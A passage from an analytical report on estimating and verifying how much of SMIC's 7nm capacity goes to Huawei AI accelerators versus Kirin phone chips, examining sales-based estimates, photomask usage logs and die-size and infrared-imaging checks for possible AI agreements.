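The size of the stock is uncertain enough to allow either row. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those shipments would have used around 2.6 million dies, including packaging losses. CSIS's sources said TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei, in which case the TSMC stock could have run out before 2026. Patel and colleagues put TSMC's total at more than 2.9 million. If that is right and SMIC made another 2.5 million in 2025, Huawei would have had around 2.8 million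 dies left over, more than twice what the 910Cs need.

A more basic problem is that Epoch AI built its estimate from the supply of memory, which is a sensible way to count finished accelerators but can miss wafers used for dies that were never packaged. Patel and colleagues expected some of SMIC's Ascend dies to go unused in 2025 because there was not enough high-bandwidth memory to package with them. SMIC could have made twice as many dies as Huawei packaged, and the number of accelerators would be the same. A calculation from units sold covers only the wafers used for those units, so an outsider has to add the wafers used for any growth in the stock of unpackaged dies.

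### Subtracting the phones

The second method starts with phone sales, which research firms track every quarter, instead of accelerators. Huawei shipped 46.7 million phones in China in 2025, according to data from the market-research firm IDC reported in Peng's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*. CnTechPost's *China's Q1 smartphone shipments slip while Huawei and Apple gain ground* (2026) gives IDC's count of 13.9 million for the first quarter of 2026.

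IDC (2026) puts the Chinese market at about 66 million phones in the second quarter. Huawei's share was 22.6 per cent, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *2026年三季度国内手机出货量同比下滑15.4%，华为成前六大厂商中唯一正增长品牌* (2026), so it shipped about 14.9 million. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) puts Huawei's third-quarter share at 21.1 per cent of 57.9 million phones, which is 12.2 million.

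That makes 41 million phones in nine months, or about 4.6 million a month. If each contains one processor the size of the Kirin 9030, the phones need 11,700 wafers a month at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 15,400 at 0.3. Subtracting these from the low and high capacity figures leaves:

| | Total capacity of 20,000 wafers a month | Total capacity of 45,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Left over at 0.1 defects per cm² | 8,300 | 33,300 |
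| Left over at 0.3 defects per cm² | 4,600 | 29,600 |

The remainder varies sevenfold, mostly because of the capacity figure. With the 60,000 wafers that Patel and colleagues expect for 2026, the remainder could be as high as 48,300.

The range widens further when the leftover wafers are converted into accelerators, because a higher defect density means that phones use more wafers and each remaining wafer yields fewer working AI dies. If every leftover wafer carried Ascend 950 dies, with two dies per package and a quarter of packages failing, the smallest remainder would yield about 890,000 accelerators a year and the largest 14.4 million. An upper bound this uncertain is not much use to someone checking a limit.

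The estimate of phone output also has errors, some of which raise it and some of which lower it. IDC's figures cover only China. TechInsights' *Huawei Struggled in Smartphone Upselling in Q2 2025* (2025) puts Huawei's worldwide shipments in that quarter at 14.2 million. IDC says Huawei's Chinese shipments grew by roughly 20 per cent over the following year, which implies about 12.4 million phones shipped in China in Q2 2025. Exports would then add about 14 per cent to the number of phones, and about 1,600 to 2,200 wafers a month.

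On the other hand, the calculation may overstate how much 7nm wafer area phones use. TechInsights also found that the average price of a Huawei phone had fallen by 29 per cent in a year, so the company was probably selling more low-end models. Some of those may have smaller processors, which take up less of a 7nm wafer, or processors that SMIC can make on an older process, which take up none.

The Kirin 9050 Pro has two stacked dies, so the calculation can no longer assume one die per phone. If each die were as large as the Kirin 9030 and Huawei tested the dies before bonding them, each working processor would use twice as much wafer as a one-die processor, plus any lost to bonding failures. If Huawei bonded the dies without testing them, each would use nearly three times as much at a 70 per cent yield, because Epoch AI points out that only about half of all two-die stacks would then have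 two good dies. If half of Huawei's phones moved to such a chip and Huawei tested every die first, the phones would need 17,500 to 23,100 wafers a month. The upper figure exceeds the entire low estimate of capacity.

Phone sales also lag chip production. A phone that reaches a shop in September contains a processor that SMIC began making months earlier, and Huawei can build up or run down its stock of processors in between. Estimates of processor shipments can change substantially after they are published. DIGITIMES raised its figure for HiSilicon's 5G phone processors by 3.8 million units after Huawei's sales held up in the second quarter of 2026. If those processors were the size of the Kirin 9030, making them would take 9,700 to 12,900 wafers. The smallest remainder in the table is 13,800 wafers over a quarter, so a revision of this size could change the answer almost completely.

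### What else is in the remainder?

Even a perfectly measured remainder would include AI dies for Cambricon, T-Head and other designers, which count as Chinese accelerators but not as Huawei's. It would also include Huawei's chips for laptops, tablets, cars and network equipment, and any server chips that SMIC makes on these lines.

Some wafers never become products. SMIC's co-CEO Zhao Haijun told investors that the company would run more engineering and research wafers in the fourth quarter of 2026, enough to lower its capacity utilization slightly, according to IT之家's *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱，本土化切换带动三领域增长* (2026). Zhao didn't say which processes they were for. A company trying to improve N+3 and develop its successor would presumably run many of them on its newest lines, and anyone estimating accelerator output by subtraction would count them all as possible accelerator wafers.

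Capacity estimates also include idle machines. 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) reports that SMIC used 97.3 per cent of its total capacity in the third quarter, which left about 13,400 12-inch wafers a month idle, less than half as many as in the second. This idle capacity is no longer enough to explain the gap between the low and high capacity estimates, even if all of it were on 7nm lines.

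### Do the two calculations agree?

Using the two methods together does rule out some combinations. At the defect density implied by CSIS's 20 per cent yield, Huawei's phones in China would need about 14,300 wafers a month, and the volume of Ascend 950s estimated by Epoch AI would need another 4,400. That total of 18,700 excludes new 910C dies, Cambricon chips, server processors and research wafers. If SMIC also had to make all the 910C dies, the total would be about 24,600.

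A capacity of under 20,000 is therefore hard to reconcile with the other published figures for 2026. It could still be right if many Huawei phones use small or older processors, if yields have improved substantially, or if Epoch AI has overestimated the number of 950s. Nikkei Asia's figure also dates from February, and SMIC was expanding. But if the phone sales, the reported yield and the accelerator estimate are all correct, SMIC's average capacity for the year is probably above 20,000.

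At the same defect density, Huawei's accelerators would need 4,400 wafers a month if the 910C dies came from stock, and about 10,300 if they did not. That is 10 to 23 per cent of a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month. This range is more useful than 5 to 71 per cent, but it relies on one second-hand yield and one of two capacity figures, and it leaves out every other AI chip designer.

### Can SMIC's revenue narrow the range?

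SMIC's published breakdown of revenue by application has no category for accelerators, but it looks like an independent check on the phone side of the split. Smartphones accounted for 14.3 per cent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and computers and tablets for 18.3 per cent, according to 凤凰网财经.

SMIC's smartphone revenue can limit the estimated price of Kirin wafers or their number, but only if the other is known. 凤凰网财经 calculates an average price of about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, which puts SMIC's wafer revenue for the quarter at roughly $3.06 billion and the smartphone part at $437 million. The processors for the 12.2 million phones that Huawei shipped in China that quarter would take between 31,300 and 41,400 wafers. If SMIC recorded all of them under smartphones, it can't have charged more than about $10,600 to $14,000 per wafer. At an assumed price of $10,000,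 the same revenue would cover at most 14,600 Kirin wafers a month. However, SMIC doesn't publish its 7nm price, and the smartphone category also includes cheaper chips, such as those that manage power.

SMIC's smartphone revenue doesn't follow Kirin production over time either. It fell by 10.3 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to 中财网's *中芯国际Q3超预期 AI配套芯片拉动成熟制程供不应求* (2026), while Huawei's phone shipments in China grew by 17.3 per cent, according to IDC. The most likely reason is that SMIC also sells chips for other brands' phones, and those brands shipped fewer phones in China, with vivo down 24.9 per cent and Xiaomi down 20.4 per cent. Changes in Huawei's stock of processors or in the price per wafer could also have contributed.

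The growth in SMIC's computer and tablet revenue is weak evidence of accelerator production. This revenue grew by 62.4 per cent, or about $215 million a quarter. At $10,000 a wafer, that is equivalent to some 7,200 wafers a month, more than enough for the Ascend 950. But industrial and automotive revenue grew by 118.8 per cent, which no one would attribute to Ascend production. Zhao attributed the recent growth in both categories to Chinese customers moving orders to domestic suppliers and to manufacturing processes that SMIC had prepared in advance.

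Zhao's account of where phone capacity went has the same limitation. IT之家 reports that as phone and some consumer orders weakened, SMIC gave the freed capacity to specialty memory and to BCD, a type of process for power-control chips. Zhao does not describe a switch from Kirin to Ascend, and his statement seems to concern older lines.

SMIC also reports revenue by wafer size. In the third quarter, 12-inch wafers accounted for 78.9 per cent of the total, according to *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note from the Chinese brokerage Everbright Securities. That share includes all the 7nm wafers, but SMIC also makes many older chips on 12-inch wafers. None of the published categories isolates 7nm revenue, which an outsider would need before trying to divide it between phones and AI.

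### What a teardown can add

Some of the best evidence for these calculations comes from laboratories that buy a chip and open it. A teardown shows the size of the die and the number of dies in a package, which are both inputs to the formulas. It can also identify the process, as TechInsights did for the Kirin 9030, and the manufacturer. Without the teardown described in Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, an outsider might have assumed that all of Huawei's 910Cs were made from SMIC's wafers.

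In some of the Kirin 9030 phones that Ahmad and Wagner opened, the memory came from the Chinese company CXMT and carried a date code for week 45 of 2025. The memory sits on top of the processor, so the two were joined after that week. The code does not date the processor die, which may have spent months in a die bank first.

A teardown can't show how many wafers SMIC made, because a Kirin 9030 looks the same whether SMIC produced a hundred thousand of them or fifty million. A teardown can't show the yield either, because the laboratory sees only a die that passed testing. However, comparing the cores on the die with the cores that software can use would show how many Huawei had switched off.

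Opening many chips would help to estimate the proportion that contain SMIC dies. If a laboratory bought 30 Ascend 910Cs at random and found TSMC dies in all of them, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of the 910Cs on sale contained SMIC dies. This would largely settle how much of the 910C's production to attribute to SMIC. The sample would have to be random, though, and data-centre accelerators are much harder to buy at random than phones. The laboratory would also need the total number of 910Cs from another source.

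## Could mask sets show which chips a line is making?

Estimates based on sales and die sizes span a wide range because nobody outside the factory can see which design SMIC printed on which wafer. The masks used on a wafer determine which chip it carries. SMIC can't make a Kirin with Ascend masks, and a lithography machine can't pattern a wafer without a mask.

A monitor who knew which masks SMIC had used, and on how many wafers, would therefore have most of the attribution already.

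### How many masks does a 7nm design need?

In Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*, Samuel Wang of the research firm Gartner estimates that making a 7nm chip without extreme-ultraviolet light can take more than 80 passes through a lithography machine, compared with 50 for a 28nm chip. This was a forecast, because no factory was yet making 7nm chips in volume. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* later reported data from ten mask makers on masks made between mid-2016 and mid-2017. A set averaged 76 masks for processes from 7nm to just under 11nm, 65 from 11nm to just under 16nm, and 25 at 130nm and above.

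Multiple patterning accounts for much of the increase. SMIC's machines can print wires about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. Ahmad and Wagner found three wiring layers at roughly that spacing in N+3, and each probably needs just one mask. For finer wires, the factory can split the pattern between two masks that each print every other line. It can also use the spacer method that SMIC uses for the fins, which turns each printed line into two or four. But that method produces long unbroken lines, which the factory needs more masks to cut into separate wires. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred works through an SMIC patent application in which one mask prints the starting lines and up to four more complete the layout, so one layer of wiring can take five masks.

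Extreme-ultraviolet machines would remove some of these steps. Samsung's 7nm process uses them and needs 20 per cent fewer masks than a version without them, according to a company announcement summarized in Chen's *Brief summary/comparison of TSMC and Samsung EUV 7nm processes*.

The only direct figure for SMIC is Patel and colleagues' estimate of more than 60 lithography layers. Together with the industry numbers, it suggests 60 to a little over 80 masks per design. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete N+3 mask set from a phone chip, so a monitor could get a more exact count from it. An accelerator's set may differ by a few masks because the upper wiring layers vary with the design.

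### One batch at the lithography machine

Suppose a carrier with 25 Ascend wafers arrives at a lithography machine for the patterning of one wiring layer. The factory's production software already has a record of which product the batch is and which steps it has completed. The software selects the recipe for the next step, which sets the exposure dose, the focus and the position of each field, and looks up the mask's identifier. If the mask isn't already in the machine's internal library, a transport system brings it from storage in a protective pod. The machine reads the identifier, the software checks it against the batch's instructions, and exposure begins. Afterwards the machine reports which wafers it exposed, with which mask and when.

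Much of this exchange follows E109, a standard that the industry association SEMI first issued in 2001 and last revised in 2017. It specifies how lithography machines, mask inspection tools and mask stores communicate with the factory's software, including how they verify each mask's identifier and track its use. Kontron AIS, which sells factory software, describes E109 as a combination of SEMI's standards for tracking wafers and managing wafer carriers, applied to masks.

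Factories keep these records for their own use, since loading the wrong mask would ruin a batch. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard* explains that tracking a mask's use and qualification helps maintain quality. SMIC may have its own system instead of E109, but a plant that switches between many designs, each with 60 to 80 masks, could hardly run without an equivalent. A monitor would mostly be asking for copies of data SMIC already collects.

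### From a log to wafers per design

The log below is invented. It covers one mask layer on a line that makes one accelerator and two phone processors.

| Batch | Mask | Declared design | Wafers exposed | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | P1 | Phone processor 1 | 25 | |
| 102 | A1 | Accelerator | 25 | |
| 103 | Q1 | Phone processor 2 | 25 | |
| 102 | A1 | Accelerator | 6 | Rework |
| 104 | A2 | Accelerator | 25 | A2 is a copy of A1 |
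| 105 | P1 | Phone processor 1 | 24 | One wafer lost earlier |

Adding up the column gives 56 accelerator wafers out of 130, or 43 per cent. This is too high because it counts reworked wafers twice. After each exposure the factory measures the pattern in the resist, and if the lines are misplaced or have the wrong width, it can strip the resist and print the layer again, as it did with six wafers of batch 102. Counting each wafer once gives 50 accelerator wafers out of 124, or 40 per cent.

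The monitor therefore needs the identity of each wafer as well as the number of exposures. If each wafer had 90 exposure fields and the machine reported only how often it had used each mask, the total for mask A1 would be 2,790 exposures. That is enough for 31 wafers, but it would not show that six of the 31 were repeats. A producer could also hide new accelerator wafers by entering them in the rework column as repeats of old ones. Wafer identities make this harder, because a genuine repeat has to match a wafer that the machine exposed earlier at the same step, and that wafer should go on to the next layer only once.

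The monitor would also need to know that mask A2 is a copy of A1. Otherwise it couldn't match 25 wafers to a design, and the accelerator share could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent.

### Why one layer may be enough

A finished wafer has gone through every layer of its design, so the monitor can count wafers at any one layer. Following one mask per design is much easier than following 60 to 80, but the choice of mask matters.

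A mask can identify a chip only if its pattern is specific to that design. The mask that prints the starting lines for N+3's fins would be a poor choice because, in Ahmad and Wagner's reconstruction, those lines form a regular grid across the whole die. Transistor masks can also be ambiguous, because a company can make two versions of a chip that differ only in wiring. A count at the transistor layers would treat both versions as the same chip.

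The monitored layer should also be one that SMIC can print only on its best machines. N+3's top two wiring layers have spacings of 1,920 and 4,600 nanometres, so SMIC could print them on much older equipment that a monitor might not be watching. M2, the third wiring layer from the bottom, looks like a better choice. It has a spacing of 40 nanometres, and Ahmad and Wagner describe it as the first layer that carries signals from one circuit cell to another, so its pattern depends heavily on the design. If SMIC makes M2 with the spacer method, as they infer, the monitor should track one of the masks used to cut the lines.

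Such a count would need few machines. At the 165 layers an hour that Patel and colleagues assume, one machine running nonstop could expose one layer on almost 119,000 wafers in a 30-day month. SMIC's estimated capacity of 45,000 wafers a month would take up 38 per cent of that time. SMIC could therefore send all its wafers through one or two monitored machines at each site for this one step, though it would lose some flexibility.

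A count at M2 would include wafers that SMIC later scrapped and wafers it had not yet finished. A second count near the end of the process would show how many wafers survived. It would also check the M2 count, since any batch recorded at the later layer but not at M2 would need an explanation.

### An inventory, a usage log and a look at the mask

An inventory of the masks in a factory would show a monitor which designs the factory is equipped to make. Dozens of new masks would arrive before the factory started producing a new accelerator. But the inventory wouldn't show how many chips the factory makes, because the same set of masks can print a hundred wafers or many thousands.

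The usage log gives the number of wafers made with each design, but it relies on the design's declared name. If SMIC registered an Ascend mask as a Kirin mask, the log would count the wafers correctly but list them as Kirin.

To check the name, the monitor has to compare the mask with the layout that the producer declared. Mask makers already compare masks with design data to find defects, but they have the data and the software. An outsider would find it harder because the shapes on a mask differ from those in the chip. Semiconductor Engineering explains that mask makers alter the pattern so that it prints correctly, adding small assist features that grow more complex with each generation. On finely patterned layers, one mask also holds only part of the pattern, such as the cuts between wires. The files can also be very large. The eBeam Initiative (2018), an industry group that surveys mask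 makers, reported up to 3.2 terabytes for one layer.

Confirming that every shape on a mask is correct is close to an unsolved problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a related task as an open research challenge: scanning a chip's physical layout to check that it matches the design code. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) warns that an insider could alter layout files or mask sets in ways that barely change how a chip works but compromise its security. The usual way to find such changes destroys the chip and takes many hours of expert work.

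A monitor counting accelerators has an easier task, because turning a phone processor into an accelerator changes most of the chip. The pattern on a mask is four times as wide and as tall as the one it prints, so a full exposure field measures 104 by 132 millimetres on the mask. An inspector could see with the naked eye whether the field holds one large die or half a dozen small ones. That check would catch an Ascend 910C mask labelled as a Kirin, but not one labelled as a server processor of similar size. Telling an accelerator from a server processor would take a closer look at the circuits, on the mask or on the finished die.

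Fine detail would matter again if an agreement defined accelerators by a small feature, such as the speed of their links to other chips. A producer might then be able to alter whether a chip counts as an accelerator by changing a few masks.

### Copies, revisions and shared masks

A single chip design can use more than one set of masks. A factory may need copies to run a popular chip on several machines at once, and a designer who finds a fault may replace the masks for a few wiring layers and keep the rest. TSMC also lets customers move a design from its 7nm process to its 6nm process with the same die size but fewer masks, so one product can have two quite different sets. The monitor would need a register that links every mask to a design and records when the factory replaces or destroys a mask.

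The register would have to be up to date. In a 2019 survey reported by Semiconductor Engineering, mask makers needed an average of 11 days to deliver a mask for processes from 7nm to just under 11nm. With monthly inspections, a factory could receive a mask, use it and remove it between visits.

Cost would do little to stop a producer from copying mask sets. Lecture slides by Baas, an engineering professor at the University of California, Davis, cite a 2016 estimate from AMD's chief technology officer of $8–10 million for a 7nm mask set, compared with $2 million at 28nm. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, an extra 7nm set costs the same as 800 to 1,000 wafers, or about eight to ten days of output for a producer hiding 3,000 wafers a month.

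If the monitor covers every lithography machine, a secret copy of a mask set doesn't help the producer much, because wafers printed with it still appear in the log under an unknown mask. A copy is more dangerous at a site the monitor doesn't cover. SMIC is already licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, and a count limited to SMIC would miss any accelerators Hua Hong printed with a second mask set.

One mask can also hold several designs. Chip companies do this with prototypes to share the cost of a mask set, and a producer could do it in volume production. An exposure field covers 858 square millimetres, enough area for one Ascend 950 computing die of 400 square millimetres and three Kirin 9030s of 140 each, if their shapes allowed it. Every wafer would then carry both products, and the monitor would have to divide each wafer by area, counting 49 per cent as AI. This wouldn't work with the 910C,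 because its die leaves only a strip less than 5 millimetres wide along the long side of the field. Mixed masks are also awkward for the producer, since they fix the ratio of the two chips and make the wafer harder to saw. The register should still list every die on a mask, not just the main one.

### Who makes SMIC's masks?

If SMIC bought its masks from independent firms, the monitor could compare the factory's register with the suppliers' sales records, but this seems unlikely to work for 7nm. *掩膜版* ("Photomasks"), a report by Liu (2026) for the brokerage Dongguan Securities, describes American and Japanese companies as the leading mask makers, while Chinese firms are expanding in older processes, display panels and some mid-range chips. For example, according to a news item reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, which is weak evidence, the Chinese firm Luxin makes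 masks for 130nm to 40nm chips at its current factory and planned to start building a factory for 28nm to 14nm masks in 2026.

SMIC's 7nm masks therefore most likely come from its own mask shop, so no outside company would have an invoice for them. The monitor would instead have to watch the machines that write the masks, which are slow. The eBeam Initiative put the average writing time at nearly 8.3 hours per mask on the most common type of electron-beam writer. If every mask in a set of 76 took that long, one writer would need 26 days for the set. Some of the simpler masks go to faster laser writers, and the finest ones probably take longer than average.

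A hidden mask set that took weeks of a mask writer's time would be fairly easy to notice in a shop under observation, but it wouldn't show up in industry-wide statistics, because 11 companies reported making almost 600,000 masks in the 2019 survey.

### Could SMIC alter the log?

SMIC needs accurate records to run the line, so keeping the true log and giving inspectors an edited copy would be less risky for it than falsifying the live system.

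To hide 1,000 accelerator wafers with 60 layers each, SMIC would have to delete 60,000 wafer exposures from the log, and the matching records from the etching and measuring tools to keep everything consistent. At 165 an hour, those exposures take 364 machine-hours. A sensor that recorded only when each lithography machine was running would reveal a large omission, because it would show activity that the log didn't explain. But it would probably miss one this small. On a line that makes 45,000 wafers a month, the missing hours would be just 2 per cent of the total, and SMIC could attribute them to tests or engineering work.

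An independent reader that recorded each mask's identifier as it entered the machine would be better, since the monitor would no longer depend on SMIC's copy. It still wouldn't detect a false label. SMIC could put a phone processor's identifier on an accelerator mask, and the log would be complete and consistent but record the wrong chip.

Relabelling has one serious weakness for the producer. Every mask in the set has to carry a false name, so inspectors could expose the whole set by examining any one mask closely enough to recognise the product. The inspectors would have to pick the masks themselves, from the machines and without notice. If they let SMIC present a mask for each design, SMIC could show them the genuine Kirin set and keep using the relabelled one as "copy 2".

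SMIC and Huawei would have good reason to object to such inspections. A mask shows part of Huawei's circuit layout, and the full set shows how SMIC corrects patterns and divides them between masks. Some of this is already known outside China, because TechInsights could reconstruct the N+3 mask set from a phone that anyone can buy. The layouts of Huawei's unreleased chips are more sensitive, and so are the corrections, which appear on the mask but not on the finished chip. A photograph just sharp enough to show the number and outline of the dies would reveal little about either.

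### Masks in proposals for AI agreements

No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to develop mask tracking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their measures into categories. Six proposals include tracking of chip production and three include inspections of chip factories, but none of the categories concerns masks.

Several proposals come close. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting factories to check that they produce only authorized designs, but doesn't explain how an inspector would recognize an unauthorized one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and test a few randomly chosen chips against them, to confirm that AI chips contain the agreed control features.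 It leaves the details of production tracking to future work.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) comes closest to proposing a log of mask use. It proposes instruments on chipmaking machines to detect a factory that under-reports its production. On a line that makes both phone and AI chips, these instruments would count all the wafers together. They could count the two types separately if they also recorded the mask identifier.

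The gap may reflect where most advanced chips come from. Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for tracking on a supply chain in which TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and only a few companies can package it or supply the memory. Their fallback, taken from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is to halt production at any factory that monitors can't track. At SMIC, that would stop production of Kirin phone chips as well as Ascend AI accelerators.

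The draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers a ban on all new AI chips in case monitoring their production proves infeasible. On SMIC's lines, even a ban would require some monitoring, because the machines would still be making phone processors. Masks would be more useful under a ban than under a quota, because a single accelerator mask in a production machine would be evidence of a violation and inspectors wouldn't have to count wafers.

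## Do die size and layout identify an AI accelerator on the wafer?

A producer can label an accelerator mask as a phone processor, but the mask will still print an accelerator. A monitor can therefore inspect the finished wafer to check what was made without relying on SMIC's records.

### What a camera can see

Before dicing, narrow lanes crossing the wafer in two directions mark where the saw or laser will cut. The lanes are usually less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, and the rectangles between them are the dies. Factories also put alignment marks and test structures in the lanes. The marks and structures repeat once per exposure field, so an inspector can tell how many dies the lithography machine prints at a time. In a photograph 6,000 pixels across, each pixel would cover 0.05 millimetres of wafer. Averaging the spacing over many lanes would give the die's dimensions more precisely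 than a single pixel allows.

An Ascend 910C die fills 78 per cent of the largest possible field, and a Kirin 9030 die fills only 16 per cent. An inspector could therefore see the difference as easily on the wafer as on the masks, since a field holds either one large die or as many as six small ones.

### Where a size rule fails

The Ascend 950 is harder to identify by die size and layout. Its two computing dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, a reduction that Epoch AI attributes to yield. Each die has less than three times the area of a Kirin 9030, compared with nearly five times for a 910C die. Two 950 dies can share an exposure field if each measures no more than 26 by 16.5 millimetres.

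That still differs clearly from a phone processor. Large chips that are neither phone processors nor accelerators are harder to tell from accelerators. Zuhair's *Teardown Reveals Huawei’s Fastest Server Chip, the Kunpeng 930* gives the sizes of the computing and input-output dies in Huawei's newest server processor. The table also includes an Nvidia network switch, a graphics chip, and the original Ascend 910, which is taken from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

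| Die | Type | Area (mm²) | Share of a full exposure field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | Phone processor | 140 | 16% |
| Kunpeng 930, computing die | Server processor | 252 | 29% |
| Nvidia NVSwitch, third generation | Network switch | 294 | 34% |
| Kunpeng 930, input-output die | Server processor | 312 | 36% |
| Ascend 950, computing die | AI accelerator | 400 | 47% |
| Ascend 910 (original), computing die | AI accelerator | 456 | 53% |
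| Nvidia AD102 | Graphics, gaming and server cards | 609 | 71% |
| Ascend 910C die | AI accelerator | 665 | 78% |

TSMC made several of these, so the table shows how big such chips can be and not what is on SMIC's lines. (TrendForce notes that sources disagree about who made the Kunpeng 930's dies.)

A cut-off at 350 square millimetres would sort every die in the table correctly except the graphics chip. A cut-off at 300 would also flag the server processor's input-output die, and one at 250 would flag everything but the Kirin. But 350 works only because it was chosen to fit these dies. A monitor who set the limit in 2025 at 450, just below the smaller of Huawei's two earlier data-centre dies, would have missed the 950. Server chips are also growing. By Zuhair's figures, the Kunpeng's input-output die grew 81 per cent in one generation, and another 12 per cent would take it to 350.

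Huawei could shrink its accelerator dies further without intending to deceive a monitor. Four dies of 200 square millimetres have the same total area as the 950's two. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, switching to the smaller dies would nearly double the working silicon from each wafer. But the dies would need more area for links to one another, and the package would have more ways to fail. A 200-square-millimetre accelerator die would be smaller than any of the server or network dies in the table, so no size cut-off could separate accelerators from those chips.

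Exact dimensions are more useful than a size cut-off. If SMIC had to declare the length and width of every die it made, an inspector could measure the dies on a wafer and look up the product. An accelerator relabelled as a Kirin would have the wrong dimensions unless Huawei had designed the two chips to match. Huawei could add blank silicon to the smaller chip to make them match, but that would waste part of every wafer of that chip.

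Die size could also reduce the number of wafers that inspectors need to examine closely. By the earlier estimates, Huawei's phones use between a quarter and three quarters of SMIC's 7nm capacity. Once inspectors had confirmed what a Kirin die contains, they could clear most of the phone wafers from photographs, with occasional closer checks for lookalike dies.

### What is on the die

At a scale of millimetres, a chip's layout shows what the designer used the area for. According to Tom's Hardware, the computing die of the original Ascend 910 has 32 AI cores, each built around units that multiply matrices. The cores form four clusters and exchange data over a mesh of wiring. The die also has four interfaces to high-bandwidth memory and five to other parts of the package.

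The Kirin 9030 contains many different blocks, and its AI unit is one of the smaller ones. Ahmad and Wagner labelled the AI unit, CPU clusters and six graphics units on a photograph of the die. A phone processor also has circuits for the camera, and usually a modem for the mobile network. A die without these is probably not a phone processor, but it could be a server processor or network switch rather than an AI accelerator.

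Repeated blocks on a die are limited evidence of an AI accelerator, because server processors have them too. The computing die of Huawei's older Kunpeng 920 server processor holds up to 32 identical CPU cores, according to Chips and Cheese's *Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and TaiShan v110 CPU Architecture*, and its memory controllers take up the top and bottom edges. The Kunpeng 930's die has 40 cores and 91 megabytes of shared cache. In a blurred image, a grid of CPU cores beside large blocks of memory could be mistaken for a grid of AI cores, so the inspector has to see what is inside the repeated block to tell them apart.

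Memory connections are more distinctive. The original 910 has four interfaces, each 1,024 bits wide, for a total of 4,096 data lines. A laptop Kirin described by Notebookcheck has four 16-bit channels, or 64 lines. Interfaces as wide as the 910's occupy a good part of the die's edge. A chip without them could still be an accelerator, though, since Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses a slower kind of memory.

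A monitor also can't identify accelerators by flagging every die with matrix units, because other chips have them too. The AI unit in a Kirin descends from the Ascend design, and its mix of cores varies by model. Ahmad and Wagner found one "Lite" and one "Tiny" core in the Kirin 9020, and one Lite and two Tiny cores in the 9030. The laptop chip has four matrix units and reaches 29 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An Ascend 950DT reaches about 1,000 trillion, some 34 times as many, using two larger dies.

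A workable rule would therefore measure how much of the die the AI cores and their memory cover, both as a share and in square millimetres. Using the share alone would wrongly flag a tiny security-camera chip that does little except recognise images, while using square millimetres alone might flag a very large processor with a modest AI unit. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis* already adds up the area of logic, memory, input-output and analogue circuits on a SMIC-made phone chip. A monitor would also need to split the logic area into AI cores and everything else.

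Some chips would remain hard to classify. Tom's Hardware also describes photographs of an Ascend 610, a chip that Huawei does not officially list. It has eight of the large AI cores, a quarter as many as the original 910, alongside 16 CPU cores and ordinary mobile memory. Tom's Hardware could only suggest that it might be for devices outside data centres. The layout did not show who would use the chip or where. Layout also can't show the intended use of Nvidia's AD102, because the same die goes into both the RTX 4090 and the L40.

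### Photographing a die through its back

On a finished wafer, the top layers of wiring hide most of the layout. Huang (2023) points out in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that these layers often form a regular grid that distributes power. Huang photographed chips from the back with infrared light. Silicon becomes transparent to light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and a digital camera can detect some of that light once its infrared filter is removed. Light sent through the back of the chip reflects off the wiring closest to the transistors.

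Huang imaged a touchscreen controller and a 55nm processor with 1,070-nanometre lamps and could make out memory blocks, data converters and areas of logic. Each pixel in the sharpest image covered about 1.1 micrometres, close to the resolution limit for that light. Individual logic gates are smaller than this, so they appear only as texture.

That should be more than enough to find AI cores. If the 25 cores on the 910B's die cover half its area, each is about 3.6 millimetres across. Such a core would be almost 2,000 pixels wide even in Huang's coarser image of the 55nm chip, where each pixel covers nearly 1.9 micrometres. Huang also expects the method to measure the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns on processes below 10nm, though the paper's images don't include such a chip.

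A whole wafer is harder to photograph this way than a packaged chip because the silicon is thicker. Huang estimates that 0.3 millimetres of silicon passes about 10 per cent of the light at the short end of the range. A standard 300-millimetre wafer is about 0.775 millimetres thick before thinning and would pass about 0.3 per cent. An inspector could use a longer wavelength and a camera made for it, or wait until the factory has thinned the wafer.

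The larger problem is interpreting the image because, as Huang notes, the viewer of a closed design doesn't know what to look for. Reference photographs would help, and some exist. TechInsights (2025) had analysed the 910B's die and completed initial work on the 910C. For an unreleased chip, the monitor would need a declared layout from Huawei or a die to take apart.

Optical imaging might identify types of logic gate as well as larger blocks. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) simulated a 45nm chip and found that about five measurements at different wavelengths and polarisations could tell types of gate apart with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. Misidentifying about one gate in ten would rule out checking the full design, but it might not matter for telling one kind of block from another. The result comes from a simulation, and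 7nm gates are much smaller.

### Taking a die apart

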